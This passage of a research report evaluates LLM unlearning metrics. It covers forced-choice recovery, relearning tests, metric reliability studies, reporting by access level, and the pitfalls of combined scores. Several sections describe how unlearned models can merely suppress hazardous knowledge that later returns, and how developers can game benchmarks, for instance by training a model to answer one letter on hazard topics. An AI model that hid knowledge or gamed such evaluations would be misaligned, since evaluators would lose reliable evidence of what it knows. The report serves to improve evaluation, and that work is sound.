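Combining the four orders raises the accuracy of both of those models to 70%, which shows that they still have the knowledge. Their letter probabilities contain the same knowledge, so only the rate of abstention distinguishes them. The model that declines answered 357 questions and got 250 right, and forced choice brings out another 450 correct answers from the 643 it declined. Its corrected score is zero only if the tester counts those 643 as errors. If the tester treats them as blanks, the classical formula gives 250 − 107/3, or about 214 known answers.

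The damaged model is hardest to distinguish from the one that knows nothing. They have the same accuracy in one order and in four, and almost the same free-answer score. The damaged model's recovered share is 10%, but the interval runs from about zero to 20%, so this doesn't reliably distinguish them either. Their log scores differ, but an intact model that never learned about instruments might also have strong, arbitrary preferences. Only their scores on the harmless questions clearly separate the two.

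A model with full knowledge of 111 answers would have the same accuracy as the one that rules out one distractor. But its log score would be about −1.24, and it could write roughly a tenth of the answers unprompted, compared with 3% for the other model.

### What the outputs cannot show

Every pair of models in the table differs on some measure that doesn't require access to the weights. But a sixth model could have its knowledge suppressed so thoroughly that it matched the ignorant model on every measure except the recovered share. Likewise, the damaged model's outputs would look the same whether or not it still contained the 600 answers.

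Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built models much like this sixth one. They trained a small base model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the base model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the base model learned it much faster than the reference model did. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The base model had therefore kept something from its original training that its outputs didn't show. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

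Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a related point for image classifiers: two models can give identical outputs for every image in a dataset and still represent the images differently inside. They also show why one reference model may not be enough. They trained ten classifiers without one class of images, then repeatedly showed each classifier five images from that class. Seven learned to recognise the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. Models unlearned with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes, faster than any of the ten. But an unusual internal state does not prove that knowledge will return. Models unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, also had internal representations far from those of the reference models, yet they never recovered the class within the allotted training.

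### Minimum reports by level of access

What a tester should publish depends on how much of the model they can access. The costs below are rough estimates for a test of 1,000 questions.

| Access | Minimum report | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written letters and replies | Accuracy with its interval and floor; how often the model chose each letter; questions declined; forced accuracy on those; graded free answers; harmless open questions | Up to 4,000 short replies per model |
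| Letter probabilities | All of that, plus accuracy and log score over four orders, and the total probability on the four letters | Another 4,000 prompts per model, with no text to grade |
| Weights | All of that, plus the controlled recovered share, with the best result from several training settings | About 18 training runs, plus a reference model |

A tester can still identify all five models in the table from written replies alone. For example, the model that prefers one letter chooses A a thousand times and then answers half of the open questions correctly. The replies total roughly half a million tokens, so a person's time checking the grading probably costs more than generating them. This report's weakness is that it depends on the model's cooperation. If the model refuses to name a letter in the second round and also declines the open questions, the tester learns only that it refuses.

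Probabilities solve this problem if the company running the model makes them available, and they also reveal partial knowledge directly. They can't rule out suppression that affects every output, so a report at this level should say that the model showed no knowledge, not that it has none.

The 18 training runs come from trying six learning rates on each of three models. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments with a one-billion-parameter model take 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. At that rate, the runs would take four and a half hours. With a model seven times as large, they might take a day or two, but they would not necessarily require a data centre. Khan, Laga and Sohel retrained models of about that size on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Training a reference model takes far more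 computing, but is unnecessary if one of EleutherAI's published models is suitable.

Dorna and colleagues recommend keeping tests that alter the weights for a final audit before release, because they require more resources and outside auditors may not have the weights. This is sensible for day-to-day development, but the audit should be compulsory for a model whose weights anyone can download, because any user could then alter them as the auditor would have.

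### How researchers have tested the metrics

A metric for unlearning should at least give different scores to models that have the knowledge and models that don't. Dorna and colleagues checked this with 60 small Llama models whose training they controlled. Thirty had learned facts about invented authors from TOFU, presented as questions and answers, reworded answers or biographies. The other thirty had not, but some of them had learned wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities, so a metric could not distinguish the two groups by the style of the training text alone.

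For each of 12 metrics, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scored higher than one without it. A useless metric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They also made many unlearned models and tested whether each metric's results held up after rounding the weights to four bits and after briefly training the models on the forgotten facts. If an unlearned model's score recovered faster than a reference model's score rose, that counted against the metric, because its earlier result had indicated that the knowledge was gone.

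Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, using 150 unlearned models and a stricter rule that penalises a metric for unwarranted falls as well as rises. The table shows five of the metrics. The overall scores combine how well a metric separates the models with how stable it is under the two changes.

| Metric | Separates models with and without the knowledge (2025) | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 |
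|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Extraction Strength measures how little of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. Exact Memorization is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the tokens before them. ROUGE counts the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data.

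Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a wrong one, much like the log score. It separated the two groups of models better than the other 11 measures did, which is encouraging for measures based on probabilities. But it changed sharply after retraining, so a low value doesn't show that the knowledge will stay removed.

None of the 12 metrics was forced-choice accuracy by letter, the usual WMDP score. The nearest evidence is in *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 metrics on models that take images and text. Classification accuracy, probably the closest of these to a multiple-choice score, got only 0.60 for separating models with and without the knowledge, while the probability of the answer got 0.92. This is a reason to doubt WMDP scores, but it doesn't show that they are unreliable, because both studies used facts about invented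 people that the models had learned in extra training.

The Unlearning Depth Score had the highest overall rating in the 2026 repeat, 0.95, though the researchers had designed this metric themselves. They copy the unlearned model's internal activations into the base model just before it produces an answer. If the base model can still answer from them, the information has survived. The score runs from 0 (fully intact) to 1 (erased to the level of a reference model). One model trained to say "I don't know" scored only 0.08, so it still had almost all the knowledge it declined to give. Without a reference model, the score loses its fixed scale but ranks models in nearly the same order. It requires access to the weights of the unlearned and base models but no retraining, so it could be a first step that takes less compute than a relearning test.

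Testers should also check the program that marks the answers. Khan, Laga and Sohel found one that accepted any reply containing the correct answer's letter. When the prompt left out the options, this program scored a model at 87%. It still gave 84% when they set it to accept a wrong letter instead, so it was hardly measuring correctness.

### Optimising against a published measure

Developers try many methods and settings and keep the ones that score well. If they want low accuracy on questions about instruments, they can train a model to answer A whenever an instrument appears. This lowers accuracy as effectively as removing the knowledge does, and is probably easier. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which methods that block answers have an advantage when the standard score counts failures to answer, and "better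 unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression.

The choice of test questions matters too. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) warns that a benchmark that doesn't specify exactly what a model should forget may encourage developers to fit their methods to the test questions. Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the material to be forgotten, because in TOFU that material is the whole target. This defence doesn't apply to WMDP, whose questions sample a much larger body of knowledge. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) shows that results can fail to generalise even when the text to be forgotten is known. After a Llama 3 model unlearned a book, the researchers generated sentences to stand in for its contents, and these scored as less thoroughly forgotten on existing metrics than the book's own text.

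When unlearning is pushed too far, a lower score on the "forgotten" questions can mean a worse result. Khan, Laga and Sohel compared 234 unlearned models with reference models that still answered 77–85% of these questions correctly, because much of the content could be inferred from other training data. Lower accuracy usually meant a closer match to the reference model's scores among the unlearned models that kept their general ability, but a worse match among the 64 that had collapsed. In one set of experiments with the strongest updates, ranking six methods by lowest accuracy gave the exact reverse of their ranking by closeness to the reference model.

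The reference model's score is a better target, but developers can also hit it without removing anything. Of the 170 models that hadn't collapsed, 132 scored closer to the reference model than the base model did, but 159 moved further from it in their internal activations.

Some methods now train a model directly on a reward for its replies. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) notes that this reward can depend on whether a reply leaks the target information, refuses or remains useful. The study examines whether scores on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, are enough to show which behaviour the training produced.

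A practical defence is to keep some measures out of the tuning. Chen, He and colleagues ran their robustness tests only after choosing a version of each model, although they made that choice using the same forgetting and ability scores they reported. For a hazard test, an outside evaluator could hold back a set of questions and a format, such as free answers. The developer could also publish how many versions it tried. More measures would make it harder to pass off suppression as removal, but each becomes less reliable once developers select for it.

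### Problems with one combined score

Suppose a benchmark scores each of the five constructed models by averaging two values: forgetting (1 minus the chance-corrected score) and the share of harmless ability that remains. The model that knows nothing gets a perfect 1.00, and so do the two that still know 600 answers. The model that can only rule out a distractor gets 0.94, and the damaged one gets 0.60. Both values are reasonable measures, but their average doesn't distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, and a reader who sees only the 0.60 can't tell whether the model was damaged or forgot too little.

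Real rankings can depend heavily on which parts go into the total. Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, ability and privacy in a harmonic mean, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. Privacy here means how closely a model resembles, under membership inference, a reference model that never saw the facts. A method called GradDiff came last of eight with 0.009 because its privacy score was almost zero. Without privacy, GradDiff came first with 0.87, and SimNPO, which had been first, fell to sixth. The reference model itself scores 0.47 by this second formula (the published table prints 0.58), behind six of the eight methods, so the second ranking is rewarding something other than removal.

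An ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, gradient ascent had the best robustness score of ten methods, 0.88, but a general ability score of 0.07. The model may have resisted attempts to recover its knowledge mainly because it could hardly answer anything. The original model, with no unlearning, had a higher overall average than three of the ten methods.

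Metric ratings have the same problem. A metric that gave every model the same score would be useless for detecting knowledge but perfectly stable. If Dorna and colleagues rated it 0.5 for separating models and 1 for stability, its overall rating would be 0.67, higher than the ratings of two of their 12 real metrics.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) states that no single score captures removal, robustness and remaining ability, and reports a panel of measures. It also gives three summary scores for ranking methods quickly. Khan, Laga and Sohel recommend publishing any combined score with its parts, their weights and how much the ranking changes when the weights change. A developer choosing whether to release a model could instead set a separate limit for each measure, so that good general ability can't compensate for 600 recoverable answers.
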